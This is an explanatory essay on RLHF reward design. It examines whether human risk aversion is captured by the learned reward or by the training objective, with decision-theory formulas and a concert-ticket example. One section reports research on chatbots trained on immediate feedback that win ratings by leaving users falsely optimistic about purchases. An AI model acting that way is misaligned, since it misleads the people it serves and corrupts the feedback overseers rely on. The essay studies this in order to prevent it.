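# Whether risk aversion belongs in a learned reward or in the objective that is optimized

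## The question, the terms and a worked example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare samples of what the system does, and a second model learns from their comparisons to give any sample a numerical score, called the learned reward and written R. Further training then adjusts the system to earn high scores. The objective is the rule that turns a range of possible scores into one number to maximize, and in most RLHF it is the plain average.

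Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a riskier one that is at least as good on average. Most people show it to some degree. A system trained on human judgments can acquire it in two ways. The people making the comparisons may rate risky behaviour lower, in which case the learned reward R already reflects their caution. The designer may also replace average reward with an objective that gives bad results extra weight. If both happen, the system can end up more cautious than the people it learned from, and if neither does, it takes gambles that those people would turn down.

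Economists and philosophers studied a closely related question long before machine learning. They asked whether "utility" measures how much a person wants something, the person's attitude toward risk, or some mixture of the two.

### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods it later used for ChatGPT, with roughly 10,000 example answers in the first step, 33,000 prompts with comparisons in the second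 and 31,000 further prompts in the third.

The usual reward model rests on a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model. It ties the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction.

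The language model's training then maximizes the average of R minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty limits over-optimization, in which training keeps raising scores after they stop reflecting what people want. It does not address risk in the sense used here, because the average is the same whether half the answers score 0 and half score 1 or every answer scores 0.5.

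Lambert reports that leading developers in 2026 run many rounds of training, use rewards that a computer can check (such as whether a mathematics answer is correct), and sometimes merge several specialist models into one. The learned reward is now one signal among several, but the question about risk still arises wherever training maximizes the average of a reward learned from people.

Much depends on whether the score applies to a risky choice or to its result. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a friend's company. People comparing two answers judge the advice with its risks, so any worry they have about losing the money affects the score. An agent that makes the investment itself might instead receive a score for each final result, such as savings lost or savings doubled. The probabilities then enter only when training averages over the results.

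Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulated a learner that overlooks people's attitude to risk. A robot moving among pedestrians chooses one of seven manoeuvres. The researchers simulated each manoeuvre 50 times in each scene, which gave a range of results that differed in such things as clearance, progress and collisions. Artificial users then compared the manoeuvres. Some ranked them by their average result. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which rare events get more weight than their probability warrants and losses count for more than equal gains. A learner that assumed users were averaging did best when they were. With risk-sensitive users, it kept choosing worse manoeuvres than a learner that could also estimate their risk attitude.

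Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner distorted the reward to fit the users' caution. That is plausible, since it could represent caution only in the reward. But they measured the quality of the chosen manoeuvre, which is indirect evidence about the recovered scores, and no human judges took part.

### Lotteries and expected utility

In decision theory a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A 75% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and $100 for certain is a trivial one. Give each outcome x a number u(x), and the lottery's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

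EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Why should anyone rank lotteries by an average? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. Their theorem starts from a person's preferences between lotteries and assumes four things about them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
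- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same share of a third lottery leaves their ranking as it was.

Given these axioms, there is a function u, the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the person prefers the first. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so we can set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check the proof that u exists and is unique except for its zero point and unit.

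The mathematics is therefore sound, and any doubt concerns the assumptions. Lambert grants that the theorem in theory gives a designer "license" to reduce preferences to a single number, but lists ways real judgments fail to meet its assumptions. Preferences drift over time, change with how an interface displays the options, and may not be transitive. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) add that preference, utility and reward came from different fields, each with its own assumptions, and that RLHF presupposes that they converge.

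In the theorem, u comes from a person's choices between lotteries, so it already contains whatever made the person cautious in those choices. Even if the person is very risk-averse about money, the plain average of u ranks the lotteries correctly, and the objective should not add further caution.

For someone who maximizes expected utility, being risk-averse about money is the same as having a concave u, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. *Attitudes Towards Risk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, derives this equivalence and defines the certainty equivalent of a lottery as the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. A risk-averse person's certainty equivalent is never above the lottery's average payoff.

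A common choice for the curve is exponential utility:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw)

Here w is wealth and a, a positive number, sets the strength of the risk aversion. Suppose a = 0.01 and a person faces a coin flip between $0 and $100. The average payoff is $50 and the certainty equivalent is about $38. If the person gets another $1,000 whatever happens, the flip is between $1,000 and $1,100, and the certainty equivalent is about $1,038, still about $12 below the average. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the gap does not depend on wealth. When payoffs follow a normal distribution, the certainty equivalent is the mean minus a/2 times the variance.

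According to the lecture notes, some economists find it more realistic for richer people to take larger risks, which CARA rules out. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that Thornley and MacAskill nevertheless recommended that same year that developers aim for CARA in how AI agents value resources, arguing that it would make deals with misaligned systems more feasible.

### Two reasons for turning down a gamble

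We can't tell why u is concave from its shape alone. Dyer and Sarin (1981) give an example in *Relative Risk Aversion*. A person finds three oranges for certain exactly as good as a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The flip yields four on average, so by the textbook definition the person is risk-averse. But suppose the person also feels that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. Then three oranges are worth half as much to them as eight, and the coin flip is worth the same on average. Their choice is fully explained by additional oranges mattering less to them after the first three, without any dislike of chance.

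Dyer and Sarin therefore use two scales. Riskless value, v, measures how strongly a person prefers one certain outcome to another, so that equal steps on v are equal improvements. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, u, represents choices between lotteries. In their account u "confounds" strength of preference with attitude to risk, and they separate the two by plotting u against v. If the curve is a straight line, the person is relatively risk neutral, like the orange eater. If it is concave, the person has some risk aversion that strength of preference does not explain, and this remainder is the relative risk attitude.

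The reason behind a choice can matter. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine three people choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Nate and Kate like the fashionable restaurant equally, more than twice as much as the other, and both put the chance of getting a table there at about 50%. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the safe option. Tate also books it, but only because he dislikes the fashionable restaurant's food. An AI assistant that stored only the bookings would treat Kate and Tate alike. But if the chance of a table rose to 95%, Kate might well want to switch, while Tate would not. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that one number can sometimes reproduce a person's choices, but they prefer to record value and risk attitude separately so that a model can track what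 each contributes.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on strength of preference, which would make u and v the same scale. Dyer and Sarin side with those who reject this view, because the axioms for strength of preference do not mention risk. They concede, however, that direct ratings of v rely on introspection and that no observed choice can confirm them. Some decision theorists go further and regard any utility function as just a convenient summary of choices. These doubts matter to a designer who wants to build on v. They do less to weaken the charge of double-counting, because that error shows up in choices between lotteries, as the example below shows.

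### Worst, Middle and Best

Suppose an AI agent is buying a concert ticket for someone. The possible outcomes are a front-row seat (Best), a balcony seat (Middle) and no ticket (Worst). The agent can buy the balcony seat now or wait for a returned front-row ticket, which turns up with probability p. If none turns up, the concert will be sold out and the person will get no ticket.

We set Worst to 0 and Best to 1. When asked only about outcomes that are certain, the person places Middle at v = 0.60, so getting a balcony seat rather than missing the concert is 1.5 times as big an improvement as moving from the balcony to the front row. When asked about gambles, the person is indifferent between a certain balcony seat and a gamble with a 75% chance of the front row and a 25% chance of missing the concert. The expected utility of that gamble is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so u(Middle) must be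 0.75.

If the person simply averaged v, a 60% chance would be enough. They require 75%, and the difference is their relative risk aversion. There are two ways to represent it mathematically.

The first transforms the value scale using u = v^k. Solving 0.60^k = 0.75 gives k = ln 0.75 / ln 0.60 = 0.563. This raises Middle from 0.60 to 0.75, leaves Worst and Best unchanged, and does not reweight the probabilities.

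The second leaves v unchanged and gives less weight to the probability of doing well, replacing p with r(p) = p^m. With Worst at 0 and Best at 1, the value of this gamble is r(p). Solving 0.75^m = 0.60 gives m = 1.776, so a 75% chance of the front row counts as 60%, which equals the value of the balcony seat. The function r is called a risk function and is central to the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility.

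The power curve is used here for convenience. One answer about one gamble fixes only one point on the curve, and other curves pass through the same point. An exponential curve does if v replaces wealth, a is about 1.36, and the curve is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Dyer and Sarin report David Bell and Howard Raiffa's argument that a rational person's u should have this exponential shape relative to v.

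A designer can now combine either scale with either way of counting probability. Each combination has a lowest value of p at which the agent stops buying the balcony seat and waits for the front row:

| Reward for Middle | How a chance p of Best counts | Agent starts to gamble at | Choice at p = 0.70 | Choice at p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.60 | p | 0.60 | gamble | gamble |
| u = 0.75 | p | 0.75 | balcony | gamble |
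| v = 0.60 | p^1.776 | 0.75 | balcony | gamble |
| u = 0.75 | p^1.776 | 0.85 | balcony | balcony |

The person's own threshold is 0.75. Both u with a plain average and v with weighted probabilities reproduce it. The two designs are interchangeable for this gamble, but they can give different results for lotteries in which all three outcomes are possible.

Using v with a plain average leaves out the person's risk attitude. The agent gambles when p is at least 0.60, so at p = 0.70 it gives up a balcony seat that the person would have kept. With u and weighted probabilities, the agent gambles only when p is at least 0.85. At p = 0.80 the person would gamble, since 0.80 exceeds 0.75. The agent weights the same chance as 0.80^1.776 = 0.67, which is below 0.75, so it buys the balcony seat.

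This last design double-counts risk aversion, because it applies a risk-averse objective to a reward that already contains the same risk aversion about the same chances. The error does not depend on the particular objective. Transforming the reward again, so that Middle scores 0.75^0.563, also puts the threshold at 0.85. At 0.80, the person accepts the gamble but the agent acting for them refuses it. This disagreement shows the mistake without using v, so even a sceptic about strength of preference can object to the result.

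Leaving the risk attitude out loses the person up to 0.15 on their own utility scale in a single choice (just above p = 0.60), and counting it twice loses them up to 0.10 (just below p = 0.85).

The words "the same chances" matter in the definition because an agent can also be made cautious about other things. For example, a designer might suspect that the reward model has misjudged how much people like front-row seats, and make the agent cautious for that reason. The person's answers about ticket gambles contained no caution about errors in a reward model, so this is a separate precaution and should be judged on its own merits.

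### The decisions in order

In the example u and v were given. A designer with a real reward model has a set of scores and, often, no record of which scale they resemble. The decisions then come in roughly this order:

1. Establish what the collected judgments measure. Did people judge certain outcomes, or options with the chances still in them?
2. Choose how to represent risk attitude, by a curved utility or by weighted probabilities.
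3. Measure strength of preference and risk attitude separately, so that each has its own number.
4. Choose the training objective. It may be the plain average or something more cautious, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over a chosen worst fraction of cases.
5. Fix the unit over which to judge risk: one response, a whole task, or everything the system does for all its users.
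6. Decide how to combine many people's judgments. One method takes each person's evaluation of the lottery and combines those (ex ante aggregation). The other combines people within each final outcome and evaluates the risk afterwards (ex post aggregation).
7. Decide whose risk attitude the system should have, which may be that of the user, the developer or the others who bear the consequences.
8. Test the trained system on gambles whose acceptable odds are known, including some, like the ticket at p = 0.80, that the people concerned would take and a double-counting system would refuse.

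## Finding out what the collected judgments measure

The scores in a reward model do not come labelled as v or u. To find out which they resemble, a designer has to look at what the developers asked people to judge. Most questions are of four kinds:

| What people do | Scale their answers identify | Can a risk attitude be inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two finished outputs | Order, plus gaps set by how often people disagree or err | Yes, about what might follow from an output |
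| Rate an output, or name a price for a better one | Strength of preference, roughly for ratings and in money for prices | Yes, about what might follow from an output |
| Choose between lotteries | u, except for its zero point and unit | Yes, about the chances in the lotteries |
| Judge an action before its results are known | The action's worth as the judge foresees it | Yes, mixed with the judge's beliefs about the chances |

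The kinds overlap: the earlier example of advice about savings involves both a finished output and an action whose results are still open.

### What comparisons identify

Fitting a reward model runs the Bradley-Terry formula backwards, from wins to scores. If A beats B in a share P of comparisons, then

R(A) − R(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is the binary logit model, which economists use to study choices such as whether to take the car or the bus. The model's only input is how often one option is chosen over the other.

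In the concert ticket example, if people prefer the front row (Best) to the balcony (Middle) 95% of the time, and the balcony to no ticket (Worst) 95% of the time, each gap is ln 19, or 2.94. With Worst at 0, Middle scores 2.94 and Best 5.89, and rescaling Best to 1 puts Middle at 0.50. With the same percentages, the result would be the same if Worst meant losing a house, because the calculation doesn't include the stakes.

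The person in the example placed Middle at 0.60 when judging certain outcomes and at 0.75 when judging gambles, but the scores learned from the comparisons match neither number. An agent that averages the learned scores gives up the balcony seat for a 50% chance of the front row. Even with the person's correct risk function, p^1.776, it gambles once the chance of the front row reaches 0.68, while the person requires 0.75.

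Comparisons would put Middle at 0.75 only if the gap below it were three times the gap above it. If Best still beats Middle 95% of the time, Middle would have to lose to Worst only once in 6,860 comparisons. There is no reason a person's dislike of gambles should produce that error rate.

Disagreement between people can also produce a number that looks like risk aversion. Nearly everyone would rather have a balcony seat than miss the concert, but some people prefer the balcony to the seats most people like best. If Middle beats Worst 99% of the time and Best beats Middle only 80% of the time, Middle gets a value of 0.77. A reviewer could easily mistake that for a risk-averse u, although nobody considered a gamble.

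*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each output has a fixed true score, that every annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a different formula, which puts Middle at 0.73 for the same 99% and 80%. The scale therefore depends partly on how the differences between annotators' biases are assumed to be distributed.

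Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible when the data are unlimited. If people never err, their comparisons can leave open any increasing transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero. If they err exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, the error rates also reveal the size of the differences in reward, so these noisy judgments identify more about the reward than perfect ones do. But this result depends, in their words, "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise".

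Real data are limited. Sun and colleagues note that a public chatbot leaderboard drew on 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, whereas developers collecting data for reward modelling usually compare each response with another only once. A single comparison can't show how often raters would prefer one response to the other, so the network has to infer that frequency from similar cases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that pooling different raters distorts the scale further, because a single shared score gives too little weight to people with strong preferences.

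Ranking responses in the right order is enough when the system chooses among responses whose scores it can look up, but the scale of the scores also matters when training averages over chance. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough because the purpose of a reward model is to pick out the best response, and their argument holds in the first case. Skalse and colleagues note that order alone is insufficient in environments with random results. In the ticket example, the order Best, Middle, Worst is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

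### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask people how strong their preferences are instead of inferring this from their choices. They first prove that no training algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model.

The proof uses two language models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to a different prompt. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons of the answers are identical, any algorithm that uses only those comparisons must return the same model to both developers, including the one who prefers the other model.

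In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small improvements in spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. Bradley-Terry does infer the strength of a preference from the frequency of wins, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two frequencies are about the same, so the formula assigns the two improvements about the same value.

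They therefore hired five labelers to state the most they would pay to get the better of two responses, and collected over 25,000 judgments. The labelers reported that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. The researchers then trained one model so that the differences between its scores matched the prices, and another on the choices alone. On pairs held back from training, the first model's squared error in predicting the prices was 55.92% lower than the second's.

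This result shows that the prices contain consistent information that the choices lack. It can't show that prices are the right scale for gambles, because the results were judged against more prices. In a second experiment, labelers instead said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on three prompts. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. This supports using prices to weigh one prompt against another, but it doesn't test attitudes to risk either.

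The data also have practical weaknesses. Nobody actually paid, a single labeler judged each training item, and labelers agreed only about 67% of the time on a separate set.

The more important limit is that the theory rules out risk aversion over money. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, maximizing the average price-based score always selects the preferred model. Their proof assumes that preferences between models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so that some score exists whose average ranks the models correctly. It also assumes that utility is "quasi-linear" in money, meaning that a person's total utility is this score plus their dollars. The price of an improvement then equals the difference in score. But someone whose utility is linear in dollars is risk-neutral over money, and therefore also over anything they value in money in this way.

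Suppose our concert-goer would pay $60 for a balcony seat rather than nothing, and another $40 to move to the front row. These prices are for exchanges without risk, and they match v = 0.60. Suppose the person also has exponential utility over the combined dollar value of their ticket and their money, with a = 0.0136. They satisfy all the axioms and would name the same prices however rich they were. Yet they want a 75% chance of the front row before they give up the balcony, while an agent that averages their prices would accept a 60% chance.

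So willingness to pay is a riskless scale, and averaging it assumes risk neutrality on that scale. It also only approximates v, since a dollar may matter less to someone who has many. The remedy solves the problem of medical errors and spelling mistakes but leaves the person's relative risk attitude to be added elsewhere.

Ratings are a cruder way of asking the same thing. Whitfill and Slocum object that a five-star response is not five times as good as a one-star response. Developers often discard even this rough information. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that annotators for early versions of Claude compared responses on an eight-point scale, but that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

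*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) infers preference strength from response times, which developers may already have. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so the method ranks comparisons by response time, separately for each annotator or similar group. In simulations it matched the performance of Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data. The paper motivates the method with a choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, where a strong preference for the good result could justify the risk. But how strong that preference must be depends on the person's attitude to risk, and response times for choices between outcomes that are certain would at best recover v.

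### Choices between lotteries

Lottery questions tell the person the probabilities. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) uses a standard form, with options such as a 50% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing. A multiple price list repeats the choice between a lottery and a guaranteed amount, raising the guaranteed amount in small steps. The amount at which someone switches to the guaranteed option gives their certainty equivalent.

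Skalse and colleagues show that if a person maximizes expected utility, enough choices of this kind determine the utility of every possible course of events, except for the zero point and the unit. The scale is therefore u, so the plain average is the right objective. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) likewise explains that a reward sometimes can't be recovered from comparisons because they don't include preferences over lotteries.

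*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) warns that choices between gambles over a good such as money reflect both a person's attitude to risk and how much each further unit is worth to them, as in the orange example. This isn't a problem for a designer who wants u and will average it, but a designer who wants to move the risk attitude into the objective has to measure v separately. The paper also notes that how a question is framed can change people's answers, so a lottery question does not guarantee a stable u.

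### Two layers of chance

Even when the scale is clear, a designer has to know which sources of chance the judges took into account. A language model's behaviour involves two. The model samples its answers, so the same request can produce good advice on one occasion and bad advice on another (the output layer). Any particular answer can then lead to different outcomes (the consequence layer).

A rater who reads a finished answer can take the consequence layer into account. Suppose the answer is "wait for a returned front-row ticket", and the chance of getting one is 80%. Waiting is worth $80 on average, but our concert-goer, with the exponential utility above, would pay only about $66 for it. The $14 difference reflects the risk of ending up with nothing. Waiting is still better than the balcony seat at $60.

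Suppose the designer simulates what happens after this advice, sees that one person in five misses the concert, and deducts another $14 for risk. The value of waiting falls to $52, and the system buys the balcony seat. This is double-counting, because both deductions are for the same people missing the concert.

At the output layer, by contrast, the ratings contain no caution about risk, because raters see one finished run at a time and each run has a definite result. Suppose one ticket-buying agent always secures a balcony seat, while another secures the front row in 70% of its runs and mistakenly buys nothing in the other 30%. Raters value the balcony seat at $60, the front row at $100 and no ticket at $0. The second agent averages $70, so it scores higher under plain averaging, even though the person would choose the certain balcony seat over a 70% chance of the front row. A risk-averse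 objective applied across runs would add the caution that the reward lacks.

A learned reward can therefore include caution about one layer but not the other. Caution is double-counted only if the reward and the objective both apply it to the same layer. When a designer proposes a risk-averse objective, a reviewer should ask what varies in the distribution it is applied to. If the consequences of a given answer vary, and raters already considered them, the objective probably repeats caution that is already in the reward. Ordinary ratings can't have covered the risk if what varies is the answers themselves.

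Rewards learned from lottery choices between outputs, such as "a 70% chance of this run and a 30% chance of that one", are an exception, because people answering those questions do see the output layer. The resulting scores are utilities, and someone who maximizes expected utility treats a 70% chance the same way whichever layer it comes from. Extra caution about the choice of output would then count risk aversion twice too.

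In pairwise comparisons, raters' caution about consequences affects which answer they rank higher. Raters like our concert-goer would prefer "wait" to "buy the balcony seat" at 80% and reverse their choice at 70%. The order then reflects their risk attitude correctly, but the size of the gap between the two answers still depends on how often raters disagree.

### Judging before and after the results

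Raters who judge an answer before seeing its consequences have to guess them, and the system they are judging can influence the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define foresight value as the expected utility of what happens next according to the rater's beliefs after talking to the system. Hindsight value is the expected utility according to a separate model of the world that the conversation has not influenced. Ordinary RLHF rewards foresight value, so a system can score well by making people too optimistic.

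They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on feedback from a language model that played the customer. One version received feedback straight after the conversation, and the other after the simulated customer had seen part of the purchase's outcome. They then tested both versions on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again.

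| Trained on | First rating | Rating after the result | Regret rate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that missed the requirement, and otherwise higher the closer the price paid was to the lowest available. The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

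A foresight judgment reflects both the rater's attitude to risk and the rater's belief about how much risk there is. A rater may give a gamble a high score because they tolerate risk or because they have been told there isn't any. Developers can't separate the two unless they recorded what raters believed about the chances.

Hindsight removes raters' false beliefs, but it also removes their caution, because a rater who already knows the result faces no risk. The formal version of the method maximizes the average of the user's utility over simulated results. If the hindsight ratings resemble v, this average leaves out relative risk aversion, and the ticket agent again gambles at 60%. A designer who adopts hindsight feedback to improve honesty will probably need a more cautious objective as well.

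Pairwise comparisons make this worse. Suppose raters see how each option turned out and then choose between "wait" and "buy the balcony seat". They prefer waiting whenever a front-row ticket turned up, which happens with probability p. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices scores waiting higher at any p above 0.50, however bad it is to miss the concert. Liang and colleagues also trained on pairwise choices, but luck played a small part in their shop because the main question was whether a product had a certain feature. Where disasters are rare, pairwise comparisons made in hindsight could favour reckless behaviour. Asking raters how much better one result was, and averaging their answers over many simulated results, avoids that particular problem.

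Another difficulty arises if people are asked whether the system made a good decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) told 692 people about a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and extend his life, but that kills 8% of those who have it. A physician, or in some versions the patient, decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average if they read that the operation had succeeded and 0.45 if they read that it had failed, although the decision and the odds were the same. The effect also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count. Such ratings measure some blend of the value of the result and the quality of the gamble.

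Later information can also make a judgment more accurate. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) examined how judges' rankings of 2,849 actions changed as they saw more of each episode. Once the whole episode was visible, actions had moved an average of 3.30 positions from their original rank. In one household task, opening the microwave scored low until the judge saw a mug being heated and learned what the action was for. The score then rose to 0.66, and reached 0.76 at the end of the episode. A designer can't assume that the difference between early and late judgments is entirely luck or entirely a correction of mistakes.

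### Changing how people form the preferences they report

Developers can also influence which kind of judgment people give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid, after teaching them how many points each event was worth. They wanted to steer people towards one of two ways of judging. "Partial return" is the total number of points collected during the drive. "Regret" measures how far each move fell short of the best available one:

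regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the expected total from position s under optimal play, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the vehicle first makes move a and then plays optimally. Their example is a lottery ticket. Partial return measures the outcome, so winning is better than losing, while regret measures the gamble itself, so buying the ticket was a bad idea.

The researchers tried three interventions. Displaying the relevant number beside each drive shifted people's choices clearly towards the intended way of judging. Training people to work out the number themselves, with ten people in each group, also did so. In an unfamiliar game, only the partial-return training still had a significant effect on the trained people's choices. The third intervention changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards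 partial return, whereas asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

They repeated the wording test in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to the problem of risk, but its results are weak. Neither new wording produced a significant shift towards its target, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved people significantly towards regret, which was not its target. With ten people per group, small effects would have been hard to detect. A designer can probably influence whether raters judge results or decisions, but should check the effect of any new wording.

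Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they do not address risk aversion. This matters because they define regret using V* and Q*, which are expected totals of points. A rater who followed the regret model exactly would approve of any gamble that raised the average, including one they would personally refuse, unless the points were on a u scale. Training raters to follow this model would remove their risk attitude from the judgments, and the designer would then have to restore it in the objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that similar methods could steer people towards preference models that include risk aversion, which would deliberately put the caution in the reward.

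## Choosing between a curved utility and weighted probabilities

Once a designer knows which chances the judges took into account, they can decide how to represent the judges' risk attitude mathematically. Expected utility theory represents all of it with the curvature of the utility function u, while rank-dependent theories keep a separate scale of value and reweight the probabilities. The economist John Quiggin published an early rank-dependent theory in 1982. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the subject of her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, extends it to probabilities that are a person's own degrees of belief.

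Both approaches reproduced the concert-goer's answer about a single gamble, so that answer is no reason to prefer one over the other. They differ in which patterns of choice they allow and in what information a reward model would need.

### Buchak's formula

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, starts with gambles that have two outcomes. The person is sure of getting at least the worse outcome, x₁, and has a chance p of getting the better one, x₂. The gamble is worth

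v(x₁) + r(p)[v(x₂) − v(x₁)]

Risk-weighted expected utility values a two-outcome gamble at its guaranteed minimum plus the possible improvement, weighting the improvement by r(p) instead of its probability p. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². A coin flip between $0 and $100 is then worth 0.5² × 100 = $25 to them.

With more outcomes, we order them from worst to best and repeat the same step for each improvement:

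REU = v(x₁) + r(P₂)[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] + r(P₃)[v(x₃) − v(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[v(xₙ) − v(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. One of Buchak's examples is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The person is certain of $1, with a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of a further $2. The ordinary average is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = $2. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or about $1.38.

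The risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it can never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to the ordinary average. A risk-averse person has a convex r, one that gets steeper as p increases, so r(p) lies below p everywhere between 0 and 1. Extra probability then matters more the more likely the outcome already is. With r(p) = p², raising a chance from 0 to 1% adds 0.0001 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199, 199 times as much.

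Buchak calls the value scale utility and writes it as u. We write it as v because the scale's plain average does not reproduce the person's choices. The scale's match with riskless value is an assumption. Buchak's theorem recovers the scale from choices between gambles, and it may not agree with how strong people say their preferences are.

The designer fitted both representations to the same answer from the concert-goer, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent has already bought the balcony seat and can enter it in a ticket exchange. There is a 32% chance of getting the front row, a 60% chance of getting a balcony seat back and an 8% chance of ending up with nothing. Using u, the exchange is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.77, which is more than the 0.75 of keeping the seat, so the agent enters. Using v and r(p) = p^1.776, the exchange is worth 0.92^1.776 × 0.60 + 0.32^1.776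 × 0.40 = 0.57, which is less than the 0.60 of keeping the seat, so the agent doesn't enter.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way no u can represent. The first is between lotteries A and B below, and the second is between C and D. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, work through them with Buchak's illustrative values of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million:

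| Lottery | Chances | Plain average | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| D | 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

People with Allais preferences choose A over B and C over D. They don't want to risk a certain million for a 10% chance of five million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept one more percentage point of risk of getting nothing for the larger prize. The risk-weighted values agree with both choices. B's value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, just below the certain million's value of 1.

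Other values for the prizes would not help expected utility. If C is better than D, then

0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides gives

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m)

If A is better than B, then

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

and subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

This is the opposite of what the choice of C required. The person's choices violate the independence axiom, because A and B differ in the same way as D and C once we remove the 89% share that the two options in each pair have in common.

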